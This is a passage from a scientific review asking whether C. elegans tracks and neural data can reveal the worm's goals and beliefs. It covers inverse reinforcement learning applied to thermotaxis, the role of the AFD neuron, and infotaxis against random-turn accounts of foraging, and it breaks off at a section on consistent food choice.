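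They compared these measurements with a simulation based on the wiring diagram, in which signals could travel along every path through the network. The simulation's *R*² was below zero, meaning that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate. They then adjusted the strength and sign of every wired connection to match the data as closely as possible. The fit improved but remained poor, so wrong strengths and signs could not fully explain the mismatch.

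Some of the missing signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to other neurons with the right receptors. Mutants with defects in this release had fewer working connections, and their responses matched the wiring diagram somewhat better. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and some of these signals arrived in less than a second. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of the whole peptide network. The network is dense, and several of its main hubs are neurons that biologists have hardly studied.

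The atlas is a better guide to activity in the worm's brain than the wiring diagram, but the researchers had to immobilise the worms to make it. The genetic changes needed for the experiment also slow the worms, which crawl at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The response of one neuron to another also varied between trials, sometimes changing from excitation to inhibition. Randi and colleagues suggest that the worm's experience and the current state of its brain may explain some of this variation.

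Hunger and experience also change how the worm navigates, as the butanone experiments show. A worm that has just lost its food searches differently from one that lost it 15 minutes ago. Researchers who use the worm for calibration therefore have to record what each animal has eaten and learned, because the correct answer can differ between two worms with the same wiring.

### Simulated worms

A complete simulation would let researchers test a method on a worm while reading all of its internal states, but recent models fall well short of this. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, published in December 2025, models only a core set of the neurons that control forward and backward crawling. Without outside input, the simulated neurons settle at constant levels that favour forward movement.

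*Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) tested whether the worm's wiring is useful for computation in general. It used the worm's connections as a fixed network and trained only a small module that reads the network's output. On the chosen tasks, randomly rewired networks of the same size often did better. The results depended heavily on how biologists had mapped the connections and on which neurons served as input and output. They are weak evidence about how the wiring performs in a worm's body, but they give no reason to expect that copying the wiring diagram into a computer will by itself produce wormlike abilities.

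A simulation may behave realistically even if its internal mechanism is wrong. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a network based on the worm's wiring to a simulated fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs, and the simulated fly walked very much like a real one. Worms have no legs, so the model cannot be a correct account of how either animal moves. The editors and reviewers at the journal *eLife* judged the evidence for this warning solid, though they asked for more extensive analysis. Similarly, researchers who calibrated a method on a simulated worm would know the right answer for the simulation, but not whether it was also right for the animal.

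### Which findings can mark a method right or wrong

The evidence is good enough to catch some mistakes and too weak to catch others.

| Claim | Strength of the evidence | What it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Worms turn sharply more often when an attractive stimulus weakens | Strong: tracks, mutants and stimulation of AWC agree | Whether a method's model of the worm's behaviour is realistic |
| Worms also curve towards the better side | Strong: the tyramine mutants still do it | Whether the list of actions is complete |
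| Worms seek the salt concentration they grew up in | Strong for the range tested | Whether a method names the right target |
| Training changes attraction to butanone | Strong for behaviour, weak on whether wants or expectations change | Whether a method ranks the groups correctly |
| Worms switch between two lasting states | Moderate: the model predicts new tracks well, but nobody has located the switch | Whether a method's errors come from ignoring memory |
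| Worms aim single turns | Good that they do so, unsettled how much and how | Nothing precise yet |
| Particular neurons hold the worm's beliefs or goals | Weak | Nothing yet |

*Concerted pulsatile and graded neural dynamics enables efficient chemotaxis in C. elegans* notes that biologists know in molecular detail how single cells navigate. This makes the bacterium better than the worm for checking methods that look for beliefs inside a system.

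An experimenter can easily change a worm's preferred salt concentration by raising the worm at a different one, but no similar treatment gives a bacterium a new preferred concentration of sugar. The worm is therefore better than a bacterium for testing whether a method that uses only behavioural data can identify the right goal and detect when it changes.

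## Inferring the worm's preferred temperature from its tracks

*C. elegans* learns its preferred temperature rather than being born with it. After several hours with food at a temperature between 15°C and 25°C, the worm will usually crawl towards that temperature on a plate that is warmer at one end, and then tends to follow lines of constant temperature. Biologists call this behaviour thermotaxis. An experimenter can set the preference by choosing the temperature at which the worm is raised, and so knows the preference before running a method that infers goals.

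The closest thing to such a trial is a study by Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*. As far as they knew, no one had applied inverse reinforcement learning to a freely moving animal. They wanted to learn how worms navigate, not to check the method, but they already knew where the worms would go and which neuron mattered most.

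### The experiment and the model

Yamaguchi and colleagues raised worms at 20°C with plenty of food. They put 80 to 150 of them in the middle of a plate without food and tracked them for 60 minutes. The temperature rose by about 0.45°C per centimetre along the plate. One plate ran from 14 to 20°C, another from 17 to 23°C and a third from 20 to 26°C. The worms gathered around 20°C on all three, which meant crawling towards warmth on the first, staying near the middle of the second and crawling towards cold on the third.

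The model describes a worm's state by two numbers, the temperature *T* and its rate of change d*T*. It leaves out the worm's position on the plate, which the worm cannot know. The default dynamics describe a worm that simply keeps going, so that its temperature continues to change at the present rate, with some random variation. A value function *v* then makes some next states more likely than they would be by default:

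P(next state | present state) ∝ default probability × exp( *v*(next state) )

Suppose a worm at 17°C is crawling towards the cold, and by default it would cool further with probability 0.8 and warm up with probability 0.2. If the value of warming up is 1 higher than the value of cooling, the formula raises the probability of warming up to 0.40. The worm is still more likely to cool, because a moving worm takes time to turn.

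This formula gives the best policy for an agent that collects a reward *r* in each state and, like Nakamura and Kobayashi's model bacterium, pays a Kullback-Leibler cost for departing from its default dynamics. The value of a state is the total reward, minus costs, that the agent can expect from there onwards. Each function determines the other:

*r*(state) = *v*(state) − log Σ [ default probability × exp( *v*(next state) ) ]

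The sum runs over the possible next states. Strictly, *r* represents what the worm wants, while *v* also reflects what helps the worm get it. At 17°C, for example, a rising temperature may be valuable only because it leads to 20°C.

To estimate *v*, Yamaguchi and colleagues divided combinations of *T* and d*T* into a grid and looked for the values of *v* that made the recorded tracks most probable. Because the data were noisy and covered the grid unevenly, they added a penalty for large differences between neighbouring squares. They set the penalty's strength by repeatedly fitting the model to eight ninths of the data and testing it on the rest. On simulated tracks with a known value function, the penalty reduced the error by 88%, but this was an easy test because the simulated worms followed the model exactly.

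### What the fitted function showed

For fed worms, the fitted function peaked where the temperature was 20°C and not changing. Two bands of high value crossed at this peak. In the diagonal band, warming was valuable below 20°C and cooling was valuable above it. In the horizontal band, a constant temperature was valuable almost regardless of its level. Yamaguchi and colleagues call the first strategy directed migration and the second isothermal migration.

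The worms could also have reached 20°C by switching abruptly from preferring warming to preferring cooling at that temperature, or by using only the temperature and ignoring its rate of change. To test the second possibility, Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted a model whose state was temperature alone, which was significantly worse at predicting new data (*p* = 0.0002). They also shuffled the temperature records 1,000 times while preserving the correlation between each reading and those shortly before it. The two bands were stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data (*p* < 0.001 for each). Simulated worms that followed the fitted function from 15, 20 or 25°C mostly ended up near 20°C.

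The researchers repeated the analysis on worms that lacked particular sensory neurons. The function stayed much the same without ASI, which senses chemicals, or without AWC, which senses odours and also responds to temperature. Without AFD, the main temperature sensor, the peak at 20°C disappeared. Value rose steadily as temperature fell and no longer depended on d*T*.

Worms raised at 20°C without food gave a third pattern. Value was lower at 20°C than at nearby temperatures, and the diagonal band was missing, but the horizontal band remained.

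### How well the method did

The function correctly peaks at 20°C, but anyone could have found that temperature by looking at where the worms gathered. A harder test would be to fit the function only to tracks from the 14–20°C plate, where worms seeking 20°C and worms seeking the warmest spot would go to the same place, and then predict the tracks on the 20–26°C plate.

The result for AFD is more impressive. AFD and AWC both respond to changes in temperature, and the analysis correctly identified AFD as the one that matters for fed worms. But Yamaguchi and colleagues had included d*T* in the model because earlier experiments had shown that AFD encodes it. An analyst who knew nothing about the worm's neurons would have had many other variables to consider. d*T* may also be too simple a choice. Díaz García, Beagan and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience-Dependent Gain Modulation Drives Thermosensory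 Responses in Behavior* that AFD accumulates temperature changes over tens of seconds, so the worm's state probably includes more of the past than the latest change.

The method also assumes that worms behave optimally, and it always produces a value function. The comparison with shuffled data rules out random wandering, but not a device that follows a fixed rule such as "turn less often while the temperature is getting closer to 20°C", which could produce the same tracks.

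Yamaguchi and colleagues also did not measure the default dynamics separately. They assumed bell-shaped random variation and chose its width to improve the predictions. They could have tracked worms on a plate at constant temperature and calculated what temperatures those tracks would have crossed on a gradient. Any difference between those temperatures and the ones worms cross on a real gradient would then be a response to temperature rather than a feature of how worms crawl.

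The horizontal band may be partly due to pauses rather than to worms following lines of constant temperature. According to the review *How Caenorhabditis elegans Senses Mechanical Stress, Temperature, and Other Physical Stimuli*, worms follow these lines only within about 2°C of the temperature they grew up in, but the fitted band extends further. A paused worm also has a d*T* of zero, whatever the temperature. The statistical test cannot rule out pauses as the cause, because shuffling the records would break them up.

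The largest omission is sharp turns. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no relationship between the fitted function and how often worms turned sharply, because the tracks contain far more data from runs than from turns. Yet worms rely heavily on sharp turns in thermotaxis. In *Bidirectional thermotaxis in Caenorhabditis elegans is mediated by distinct sensorimotor strategies* (2014), Luo, Cook and colleagues tracked worms on a shallower gradient of 0.2°C per centimetre. Worms heading for colder places turned less often while they were cooling and aimed their turns towards the cold. Worms heading for warmer places only aimed their turns. Runs did not curve towards the preferred side in either case.

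Other researchers have found such curving. In 2020 Muneki Ikeda and his colleagues estimated how much turning and curving each contribute to thermotaxis. They simulated worms using data from real tracks, but replaced the data for either turning or curving with data from plates without a temperature gradient. In *Persistent thermal input controls steering behavior in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2021), Ikeda, Matsumoto and Izquierdo built a simplified model of the circuit from AFD to the neck muscles and ran 200 computer searches for connection strengths that reproduced movement towards warmth. Eight succeeded. Their solutions shared no obvious pattern of connection strengths, but in all of them the worm crawled straighter as it warmed and in tighter curves as it cooled.

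Ikeda and colleagues simulated worms that curved to a random side, but more tightly while cooling. The worms still drifted towards warmth and, on average, even appeared to curve towards it. Tracks that curve towards the warmer side on average therefore do not show that the worm can tell which side is warmer.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' function thus peaks at the right temperature but leaves out a main way that worms reach it. This is encouraging for goal attribution, because a rough model of behaviour was enough to find the target. It also means that finding the right target is weak evidence that the rest of the fitted function is correct.

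### A preference that starvation hides

The negative result at 20°C for starved worms needs similar care, because biologists disagree about whether such worms avoid the temperature they grew up at or just stop seeking it. *Feeding state functionally reconfigures a sensory circuit to drive thermosensory behavioral plasticity* reports that worms starved for three hours lost their preference and turned in nearly random directions.

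How long the worms were starved may explain part of the disagreement. Roman, Palanski and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-dimensional structure of C. elegans thermal learning*, kept single worms for up to four hours in droplets without food, each slightly warmer on one side. Worms raised at 15°C at first stayed mostly on the cold side, but their preference faded and reversed after about three hours. Worms raised at 25°C at first preferred the warm side, and their preference reversed after about two hours. Longer starvation before the test also turned attraction into avoidance.

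This affects the fed worms too. Yamaguchi and colleagues also recorded them without food, for 60 minutes, and assumed that the value function stayed the same throughout. The preference probably weakened during that hour, so the fitted function would be an average over that time. Fitting the first and last 20 minutes separately would show how much the preference changed.

In the best explanation Roman and colleagues found for their data, the worm gets used to the temperature it experiences, with or without food, and separately learns to avoid temperatures at which it finds no food. Mutants that lack the insulin-like signal INS-1 kept their original preference throughout the experiment, as expected if they have only the first of these processes. These results complicate Yamaguchi and colleagues' suggestion that fed worms seek 20°C because they associate it with food.

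The three-hour starvation experiments revealed where the change happens. Starvation hardly affected the responses of AFD or of AIY, the interneuron to which AFD mainly connects. AWC, however, responded more strongly to warming and inhibited another interneuron, AIA. The worms then made many turns that had nothing to do with the temperature. (Matsuyama and Mori (2020), in *Neural Coding of Thermal Preferences in the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, report that experience alters the relative timing of responses in sensory neurons and interneurons, so the link between AFD and AIY may change too.)

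To check this explanation, the researchers gave AWC a channel that shuts the neuron down when the worm absorbs histamine. Starved worms with AWC shut down during the test crawled towards the cold again, as fed worms do when they are too warm. The worms had not eaten or learned anything in the meantime, so the machinery for thermotaxis must have been intact. The test plates were warmer than 20°C throughout, so the experiment does not show that the worms would have stopped there.

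The function fitted to starved worms describes their behavior, but it does not show whether they have lost the preference or another circuit overrides it. Removing AWC made little difference to the function for fed worms, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test its removal in starved worms. If the override explanation is right, the diagonal band should return in starved worms without AWC.

### Do worms without AFD want to be cold?

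Taken literally, the function fitted to worms without AFD means that their goal has changed from 20°C to the coldest place available. Yamaguchi and colleagues describe these worms as aiming, inefficiently, for lower temperatures. But AFD is the worm's main temperature sensor, so a worm without it could end up in the cold without aiming for it.

Suppose a worm wants 20°C but its thermometer reads 5°C too high. It will settle at 15°C, where the reading is 20°C. If *u* is the value it places on each reading, the function fitted to its tracks will be:

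*v*(*T*) = *u*(*T* + 5)

This function peaks at 15°C. A worm with an accurate thermometer and a preference for 15°C would produce the same function. No amount of tracking can distinguish the two, just as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that behaviour alone cannot distinguish a goal from a planner.

This problem arises naturally in ageing worms. *Age‐dependent changes in response property and morphology of a thermosensory neuron* reports that six-day-old adults raised at 20°C gather at about 17°C, and those raised at 17°C gather at about 14°C. They may have come to prefer places 3°C cooler than where they grew up, or they may sense temperatures as 3°C warmer than they are. The study links the shift to changes in the thermosensory neuron AFD, which makes the second explanation plausible.

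For worms without AFD, the most direct evidence comes from laser surgery. Chung, Clark and colleagues (2006), in *The role of the AFD neuron in C. elegans thermotaxis*, cut only the fibres that connect AFD to its temperature-sensing tips, leaving the rest of the cell and its connections in place. They put worms raised at 20°C in tiny droplets, warmed and cooled each droplet by 1°C every minute, and counted turns:

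index = (turns while warming − turns while cooling) / (all turns)

A positive index means the worm tends to move towards the cold. Worms with intact fibres had a strongly positive index when the droplet was around 23°C and only a slightly positive one when it was around 18°C. After Chung and colleagues cut the fibres on both sides, the index was weakly positive at both temperatures. Killing the whole neuron had much the same effect.

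Chung and colleagues conclude that the worm has a mechanism for moving towards the cold and that AFD controls when it operates. Without AFD, the mechanism runs weakly at every temperature. Even a weak bias could carry worms to the cold end of a plate over an hour, so Chung and colleagues warn that gathering in the cold doesn't imply that any pathway in the worm aims for the cold. However, Luo and colleagues point out that Chung's index measures only how often worms turn, so it misses how they reach warmer places, which is by aiming their turns.

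On Luo and colleagues' shallower gradient, worms without AFD hardly moved towards the warm or the cold side. If they had acquired a goal of being cold, they should have pursued it there too, as normal worms raised at 15°C did. This counts against a new goal, although the remaining sensors may not have been sensitive enough to detect such a small temperature difference.

Hawk, Calvo and colleagues (2017), in *Integration of plasticity mechanisms within a single sensory neuron of C. elegans*, also changed worms' temperature preference without changing how the temperature-sensing neuron AFD responds to temperature. They found that experience controls how readily AFD passes its signals to another neuron, AIY. AIY responded to warming in 36% of worms whose upbringing should send them towards the cold, compared with 68% of those that should move towards warmth. When the researchers built an artificial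 electrical connection between the two neurons, worms that should have moved towards the cold moved towards warmth instead.

The table compares these cases. PKC-1 is an enzyme that regulates AFD's signals to AIY. The row on missing receptors comes from *Neuronal temperature perception induces specific defenses that enable C. elegans to cope*, a study of how temperature affects the worm's resistance to hydrogen peroxide.

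| Change to the worm | Does AFD still respond to temperature? | Where the worm goes |
|---|---|---|
| AFD killed | No | To the cold at 0.45°C per centimetre, hardly anywhere at 0.2°C |
| AFD's three temperature receptors missing | No | No preference |
| AIY killed | Yes | To the cold |
| PKC-1 always active in AFD | Yes | To the cold |
| PKC-1 missing | Yes | To the warmth |
| Artificial connection between AFD and AIY | Yes | To the warmth |

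Worms without AFD and worms without AIY both gather in the cold, so value functions fitted to their tracks could look similar. But worms without AIY need AFD to get there. When Luo and colleagues removed both neurons, the movement towards the cold largely disappeared. Because worms without AIY still use AFD as a temperature sensor to reach the cold, "seeks cold" describes them much better than it describes worms without AFD.

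### Experiments that could decide

Killing the AFD neuron is a poor way to separate the worm's temperature sensing from its temperature preference, because AFD may be involved in both. Hawk and colleagues found that AFD's sensitivity adjusts to new surroundings within minutes while the worm's preference lasts for hours, and concluded that AFD's sensory responses do not store the preference. More recently, Díaz García and colleagues found that AFD responds most strongly to changes near the preferred temperature, so its signals carry information about the preference. If they are right, killing AFD destroys the worm's temperature sensor and part of its record of the preferred temperature, leaving the worm with neither its old goal nor a new one.

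Shutting AFD down reversibly would be more informative. Researchers could raise worms at 15, 20 or 25°C, silence AFD with histamine during one test, then let it recover and test the worms again without first returning them to the temperature they grew up in. If each group moved back to the temperature it was raised at, the preference must have survived while AFD was off. If none did, the shutdown had erased the preference or kept the worms from using it. Because the preference fades without food, they would have to finish within an hour or two and test untreated worms alongside.

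They could also try to replace the missing signal with light pulses that imitate AFD's normal activity. Worms without AFD's temperature receptors still have the neuron and its connections. If the pulses led such worms to the temperature they grew up in, the worms would have lacked only a sensor.

A method for inferring goals could use such data if it modelled sensing separately. *Implementation of reinforcement learning in chemical reaction networks* (2026) partly does this for *Chlamydomonas*, a single-celled alga that swims in response to light. The researchers used 26 recorded tracks to fit a POMDP, a decision model with hidden states, and reserved four tracks for testing. They first estimated how the alga moves and what it observes, then held those estimates fixed while inferring its reward.

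No one appears to have done the same for worms, and Ashwood, Jha and Pillow noted in 2022 that neuroscientists had made little use of inverse reinforcement learning. Estimating observations and rewards from the same tracks would still not distinguish the worm with the faulty thermometer from the worm that prefers 15°C. But in *C. elegans*, researchers can measure what AFD senses and give the method that data. They could then give an analyst tracks and AFD recordings from the worms in the table without saying which was which. The analyst should infer a failed sensor in the worms without temperature receptors, and a working sensor with a changed preference in those with the artificial connection.

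## Whether the worm searches like a Bayesian

Unlike a worm on a temperature gradient, a worm moved from a patch of bacteria to a bare plate has no gradient to follow, but its search still has a pattern. For about 15 minutes it turns often and stays near where it was put down, which biologists call local search. It then switches to global search, in which it turns less and makes longer runs that carry it much further away. Insects, fish, birds and mammals search in a similar way.

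The pattern would make sense for an animal that believes food is nearby and gradually abandons that belief as it finds none. But an animal with no beliefs about food could produce the same pattern, and researchers have built models of both kinds of animal.

### Moving to learn the most

Infotaxis is a search strategy that Massimo Vergassola and two colleagues proposed in 2007 for surroundings without a usable gradient, such as turbulent air. The searcher keeps a belief map, which gives the probability that the food is in each place. It always makes the move that it expects to reduce the entropy of this map the most. For a move to place *r*, the calculation is:

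expected change = *P*(*r*) × (−*S*) + (1 − *P*(*r*)) × (ρ₀ Δ*S*₀ + ρ₁ Δ*S*₁)

*S* is the current entropy, and *P*(*r*) is the probability that the food is at *r*. Finding it there would remove all the uncertainty. If the food is not there, the searcher will smell nothing with probability ρ₀ or smell food with probability ρ₁. Δ*S*₀ and Δ*S*₁ are the changes in entropy when the searcher updates the map after each of these results.

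Suppose a worm is in the middle of a small grid, with this belief map:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Centre | 0.4 | 0 (worm) | 0.2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The map has an entropy of 1.92 bits. For simplicity, suppose that odour reaches only the squares directly above and below the food, and that the worm always detects the odour there.

If the worm moves left, it has a 40% chance of finding the food. If it doesn't find the food there, three equally likely squares remain, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. The expected entropy after the move is 0.6 × 1.58 = 0.95 bits, a drop of 0.97 bits.

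If the worm moves right, it has a 20% chance of finding the food. It also has a 40% chance of smelling food above or below, which leaves two equally likely squares and an entropy of 1 bit. The remaining 40% of the time, it smells nothing, so the food must be on the left. The expected entropy is 0.4 bits, a drop of 1.52 bits. The worm therefore moves right, although the food is twice as likely to be in the square on its left.

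### Infotaxis on a bare plate

Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee (2014), in *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans*, applied this strategy to worms that had just lost their food. They left young worms overnight on a circular patch of *E. coli*, then moved them to a plate without food. Filter paper soaked in copper sulphate, which worms avoid, kept them inside a one-inch square. A camera recorded them for 30 minutes.

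The simulated searcher had a map of 128 by 128 squares. Its initial belief about where the food was formed a bell-shaped hill of probability around the starting point, with a tiny chance that the map held no food. Each time it smelled nothing, it used Bayes' rule to lower the probability of food nearby and raise it elsewhere. It first headed for the top of the hill, then moved outwards in a rough spiral. When it had become almost certain that the food was elsewhere, it left in a nearly straight line for the edge of the map.

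This change of belief is sudden because the evidence multiplies the odds. In the simulations, the initial probability of food elsewhere was about one in 10¹⁰⁰. Each second without odour must multiply the odds of "elsewhere" by about 1.3, on average, to make them even after 15 minutes. If every second has this effect, the probability of "elsewhere" is still only about one in seven million a minute before the odds become even. It then rises from 1% to 99% in 35 seconds. Nothing in a worm's life could justify such extreme initial certainty, but Calhoun and colleagues found that the switch was abrupt for any initial probability above zero.

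They adjusted the width of the hill, the distance over which odour spreads, and the initial certainty to match how far the worms had travelled by the end of local search. With the same values, the model also predicted how long local search lasted in different worms. The predicted and measured durations did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.45). This is a success for the model, although distance and duration are related, so the second result was not an entirely independent test. In individual tracks, the change from local to global search took only a few minutes, as the model predicted.

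The only rival model that Calhoun and colleagues fitted was chemotaxis. In this model, leaving the food causes a large drop in odour, which makes the worm turn more until it adapts. The model predicts too few early turns if adaptation is fast, and too gradual a change in turning if it is slow. It also predicts fewer turns after a worm leaves diluted food, because the drop in odour is smaller, but they found no such effect. They did not manipulate any neurons.

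The model fits the worm's search better than one simple form of chemotaxis does, but this does not show that the worm has a belief map or that its goal is information. Seeking information and seeking food lead to similar searches when the food stays still. Calhoun and colleagues note that the two goals can diverge when the food moves, because a searcher may know exactly where the food is and still fail to catch it.

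### A turn rate that fades

A much larger set of tracks showed a less consistent pattern. López-Cruz (2019), in *Neural Mechanisms that Control an Innate Foraging Behavior in Caenorhabditis Elegans*, followed 1,631 worms for 45 minutes after they left food. About 93% turned more in the first 20 minutes than in the last 20, but only 50.7% showed a single abrupt change. In those worms, local search lasted from 3 to 26 minutes. The rest changed several times or showed no clear change, even when they shared a plate with worms that switched abruptly.

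Margolis and Gordus (2025), in *A stochastic explanation for observed local-to-global foraging states in Caenorhabditis elegans*, reanalysed these tracks and found no clear boundary between worms that switched and worms that did not. They proposed that every worm turns at random, at a rate that fades smoothly:

turns per minute = 1.49 exp(−0.11*t*) + 0.19

Here *t* is the number of minutes since the worm left food. The average rate falls from about 1.7 turns per minute at the start to 0.5 after 15 minutes and 0.2 after 40. The model contains no belief, accumulation of evidence or switch.

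They fitted this curve to the average of all the worms and took each simulated worm's initial rate from the range in the data. The 1,631 simulated worms showed abrupt and gradual changes in roughly the same mix as the real ones. Abrupt changes appeared because random events bunch together. Even if a worm turns once a minute on average throughout, about 5% of the gaps between turns will exceed three minutes, so it can seem to change strategy without any internal change.

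The simulated changes came slightly later than the real ones. Margolis and Gordus point out that real worms may have turned more at first because they crossed one another's scent trails, which the simulation left out. But they expect these crossings to delay the fall in turning, so they would not explain why the real changes came earlier.

Margolis and Gordus also tried a version in which each worm dropped from a high turn rate to a low one at a random moment. It matched the average curve equally well but fitted the individual worms significantly worse. This counts against that kind of switch but not against infotaxis, because about 10% of worms in the two-state version switch in the first minute, and a searcher that has to accumulate evidence would rarely switch so soon. They did not fit infotaxis to the tracks, so they did not compare the two explanations directly.

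Their result weakens one argument for infotaxis. Calhoun and colleagues treated sudden changes in single tracks as support for it, but a smoothly fading turn rate can produce the same changes, and it also explains the worms that never seem to switch.

### Where random turns come from

Roberts, Augustine and colleagues (2016) modelled the worm's turns in *A stochastic neuronal model predicts random search behaviors at multiple spatial scales*. They painted a black spot on each worm and tracked the spot 30 times a second, to within half a micrometre, for 10 minutes after the worm left food. The data covered 501 worms, including mutants and worms with particular neurons destroyed.

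The model by Roberts and colleagues has two groups of command neurons, one for crawling forwards and one for crawling backwards. Each group turns on and off at random and influences the other. When only one group is on, the worm crawls in the corresponding direction, and when both or neither are on, it pauses. The model correctly predicted the effects of several mutations and of destroying neurons, which they had not used to fit it.

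The 10-minute recordings are too short to show when or why local search ends, so this model is compatible with both explanations of the switch. A slow signal from elsewhere in the brain could lengthen the forward runs, whether that signal was a fading memory or growing evidence that the food had gone.

But the tracks are evidence about the shape of the search. Worms kept roughly the same heading for up to 10 seconds and lost it within about 30. Infotaxis produces a spiral that mostly avoids ground already searched, whereas random turning often leads back over it. Calhoun and colleagues recognise this difference, and suggest that a random walk with a simple internal signal for when to leave could approximate infotaxis.

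### What past food changes

If the worm has a belief about where food is, its past experience should shape that belief. Infotaxis predicts that worms from wider patches will search locally for longer, because they expect food to be spread over a larger area. The chemotaxis model predicts the opposite.

Calhoun (2014) reports in *Mechanisms for optimal decision making in small neural circuits* that worms from larger patches do turn more during local search. This held for several kinds of bacteria but not for global search. When Calhoun moved worms from one kind of bacteria to another, 45 minutes on the new kind was enough to change their later search.

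The worm can behave this way without measuring a patch. On a small patch it meets the edge more often, so the food it senses varies more. *Neural Mechanisms for Evaluating Environmental Variability in Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015) identifies a pair of sensory neurons that respond to this variability and a circuit that uses dopamine, a chemical messenger, to adjust the later search. CREB, a protein that regulates genes, sets the period over which the worm averages its experience.

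These results fit infotaxis better than simple chemotaxis, but a turn rate that starts at a level set by experience on food and then fades could also explain them. Counting turns does not distinguish the two explanations. Infotaxis predicts that a larger patch will delay the end of local search, while a higher initial rate could produce more turns without changing how quickly the rate fades.

The evidence on diluted food is inconsistent. López-Cruz kept worms for 45 minutes on bacteria at normal strength or diluted 10-fold or 100-fold, and those from diluted food turned less during local search. This contradicts one of the main results that Calhoun and colleagues used to argue against chemotaxis. The results may differ because their standard procedure left worms on the bacteria overnight, which might have given thin patches time to grow.

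Infotaxis also has trouble explaining why worms turn less after thin food. Thin food gives off less odour, so smelling nothing is weaker evidence that it is absent, and a worm that expected more of it should take longer to give up. A fading memory could explain the result if the memory of thin food started out weaker. But Calhoun also found that worms from *Bacillus megaterium*, a poor food, turned more than worms from two strains of *E. coli*, so better food does not always lead to a more intense search.

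### Sensory signals, hunger and an unknown clock

López-Cruz traced part of the mechanism by disabling and restoring signals in particular neurons. After a worm leaves food, neurons that sense chemicals inhibit the interneuron AIA, and neurons that sense touch inhibit another neuron, ADE. Both groups do this through the transmitter glutamate, which acts on the receptor MGL-1. AIA and ADE normally suppress turns, so inhibiting either makes the worm turn more.

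Mutants without MGL-1 searched poorly, but restoring the receptor in AIA or ADE alone brought local search back. Removing glutamate from either the chemical sensors or the touch sensors had little effect, while removing it from both greatly reduced local search. Either sense alone is therefore enough to signal to the worm's brain that food has gone.

The activity of ASK, a neuron that senses chemicals, also changes with the time since the worm left food. It is high after the worm leaves, with occasional dips, and López-Cruz recorded more dips 40 to 50 minutes after food than in the first 10 minutes. This increase could be part of a record of elapsed time, or of growing evidence that food is absent. The worms were held still in a narrow chamber, so the dips became more frequent without the worms searching new ground. But a stationary worm still gains some evidence that food is absent when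 it smells none.

ASK and AIA do not appear to be the whole mechanism that times local search. López-Cruz permanently blocked the release of transmitters from AIA or ADE in mutants without MGL-1, and the worms still changed from local to global search. What ends local search remains unknown. In Medical Xpress (2019), Cori Bargmann, who supervised the work, described the change as forgetting. Infotaxis gives the opposite explanation, that the worm leaves because it has learned something.

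Hunger also affects local search. After López-Cruz used light to stop worms on food from swallowing for 45 minutes, the worms hardly searched locally. Stopping them for 10 or 20 minutes had little effect, so time since the last meal probably does not set the usual 15-minute limit on local search. *AMPK acts as a molecular trigger to coordinate glutamatergic signals* reports that starving worms need an energy sensor in two interneurons to switch from local to distant exploration.

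After worms had gone 45 minutes without food, López-Cruz put them back on bacteria for five minutes and removed them again. They did not resume local search, although they had just had strong evidence of food. Fifteen minutes on food restored some local search, and 30 minutes restored it fully. Because the infotaxis model leaves out hunger, this result does not clearly count against it. The worms may have failed to update a belief, or they may have updated it but been too hungry to search locally.

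### Three meanings of "Bayesian"

Researchers can mean at least three different things when they say that a worm searches like a Bayesian:

- Its behaviour matches that of a Bayesian searcher, whatever mechanism produces it.
- Its mechanism follows a cheap rule that gives nearly the same results in familiar surroundings.
- Its mechanism holds an estimate of where the food is, updates it on evidence and uses it to choose movements.

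Virgo and colleagues test formally for internal states that update as beliefs, and Nakamura and Kobayashi use optimal filtering to model receptor activity in bacteria as an estimate that updates this way. Calhoun and colleagues claim less for the worm. They show that a single noisy quantity that rises to a threshold can reproduce the timing of infotaxis. They hypothesize that the worm could learn how fast this quantity should rise, and that a circuit of perhaps three neurons would be enough.

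The rising quantity could come from a simple rule or be an estimate, depending on what makes it rise. If it rises only with time, it is a timer whose speed happens to suit the worm's surroundings. If it rises faster when failing to smell food is stronger evidence that none is nearby, it behaves like an estimate of the probability that the food is elsewhere.

The table compares infotaxis with the fading turn rate. The last two rows are predictions that researchers could test.

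| Observation or test | Infotaxis | Fading turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of local search | Fits the measured distribution | Fits most of the variation, but changes come slightly late |
| Worms with no single abrupt change | Does not predict them | Predicts them |
| More turns after a larger patch | Predicts a longer local search | Needs experience to change the initial rate or the speed of fading |
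| Fewer turns after diluted food | Does not predict them | Needs a lower initial rate |
| Ground already searched | The worm mostly avoids it | The worm crosses it by chance |
| Less ground searched in the same time | Local search lasts longer | No difference |

The evidence best supports the view that the worm follows a simple rule that takes little computation. Its behaviour matches Bayesian search well in timing but poorly in path, and the match is also poor for the many worms that do not switch abruptly. There is no direct evidence that the worm estimates where its food is. There is better evidence that it stores information about how variable its food has been, although nobody has shown that it updates this information by Bayes' rule.

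To test whether worms use a timer or estimate where food is, researchers could vary how much ground worms search while keeping their time off food the same. They could put worms on bare plates inside rings of two sizes for eight minutes, then remove the rings. If worms estimate where food is, those from the small rings should continue local search for longer because they have searched less ground. If a timer controls their turns, both groups should behave alike. Worms in small rings would hit the barrier more often, so the researchers would also need a group that met the same barrier while free to search a larger area.

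If the groups did differ, researchers could look for the estimate inside the worm. They could record ASK and its neighbours to find activity that tracked the amount of ground searched rather than elapsed time, then use light to change that activity partway through a search. If a neuron holds the estimate, pushing its activity towards "elsewhere" should make the worm leave sooner, and pushing it the other way should make the worm stay longer.

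## Consistent food choice as evidence of a goal

A worm searching for food may find several kinds of bacteria close together, and how it divides its feeding among them could also be evidence of a goal. Economists have a test for whether choices are consistent enough for some utility function to explain them. Researchers can apply this test to a worm because it requires no information about brains or motives.

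### An inconsistent shopper

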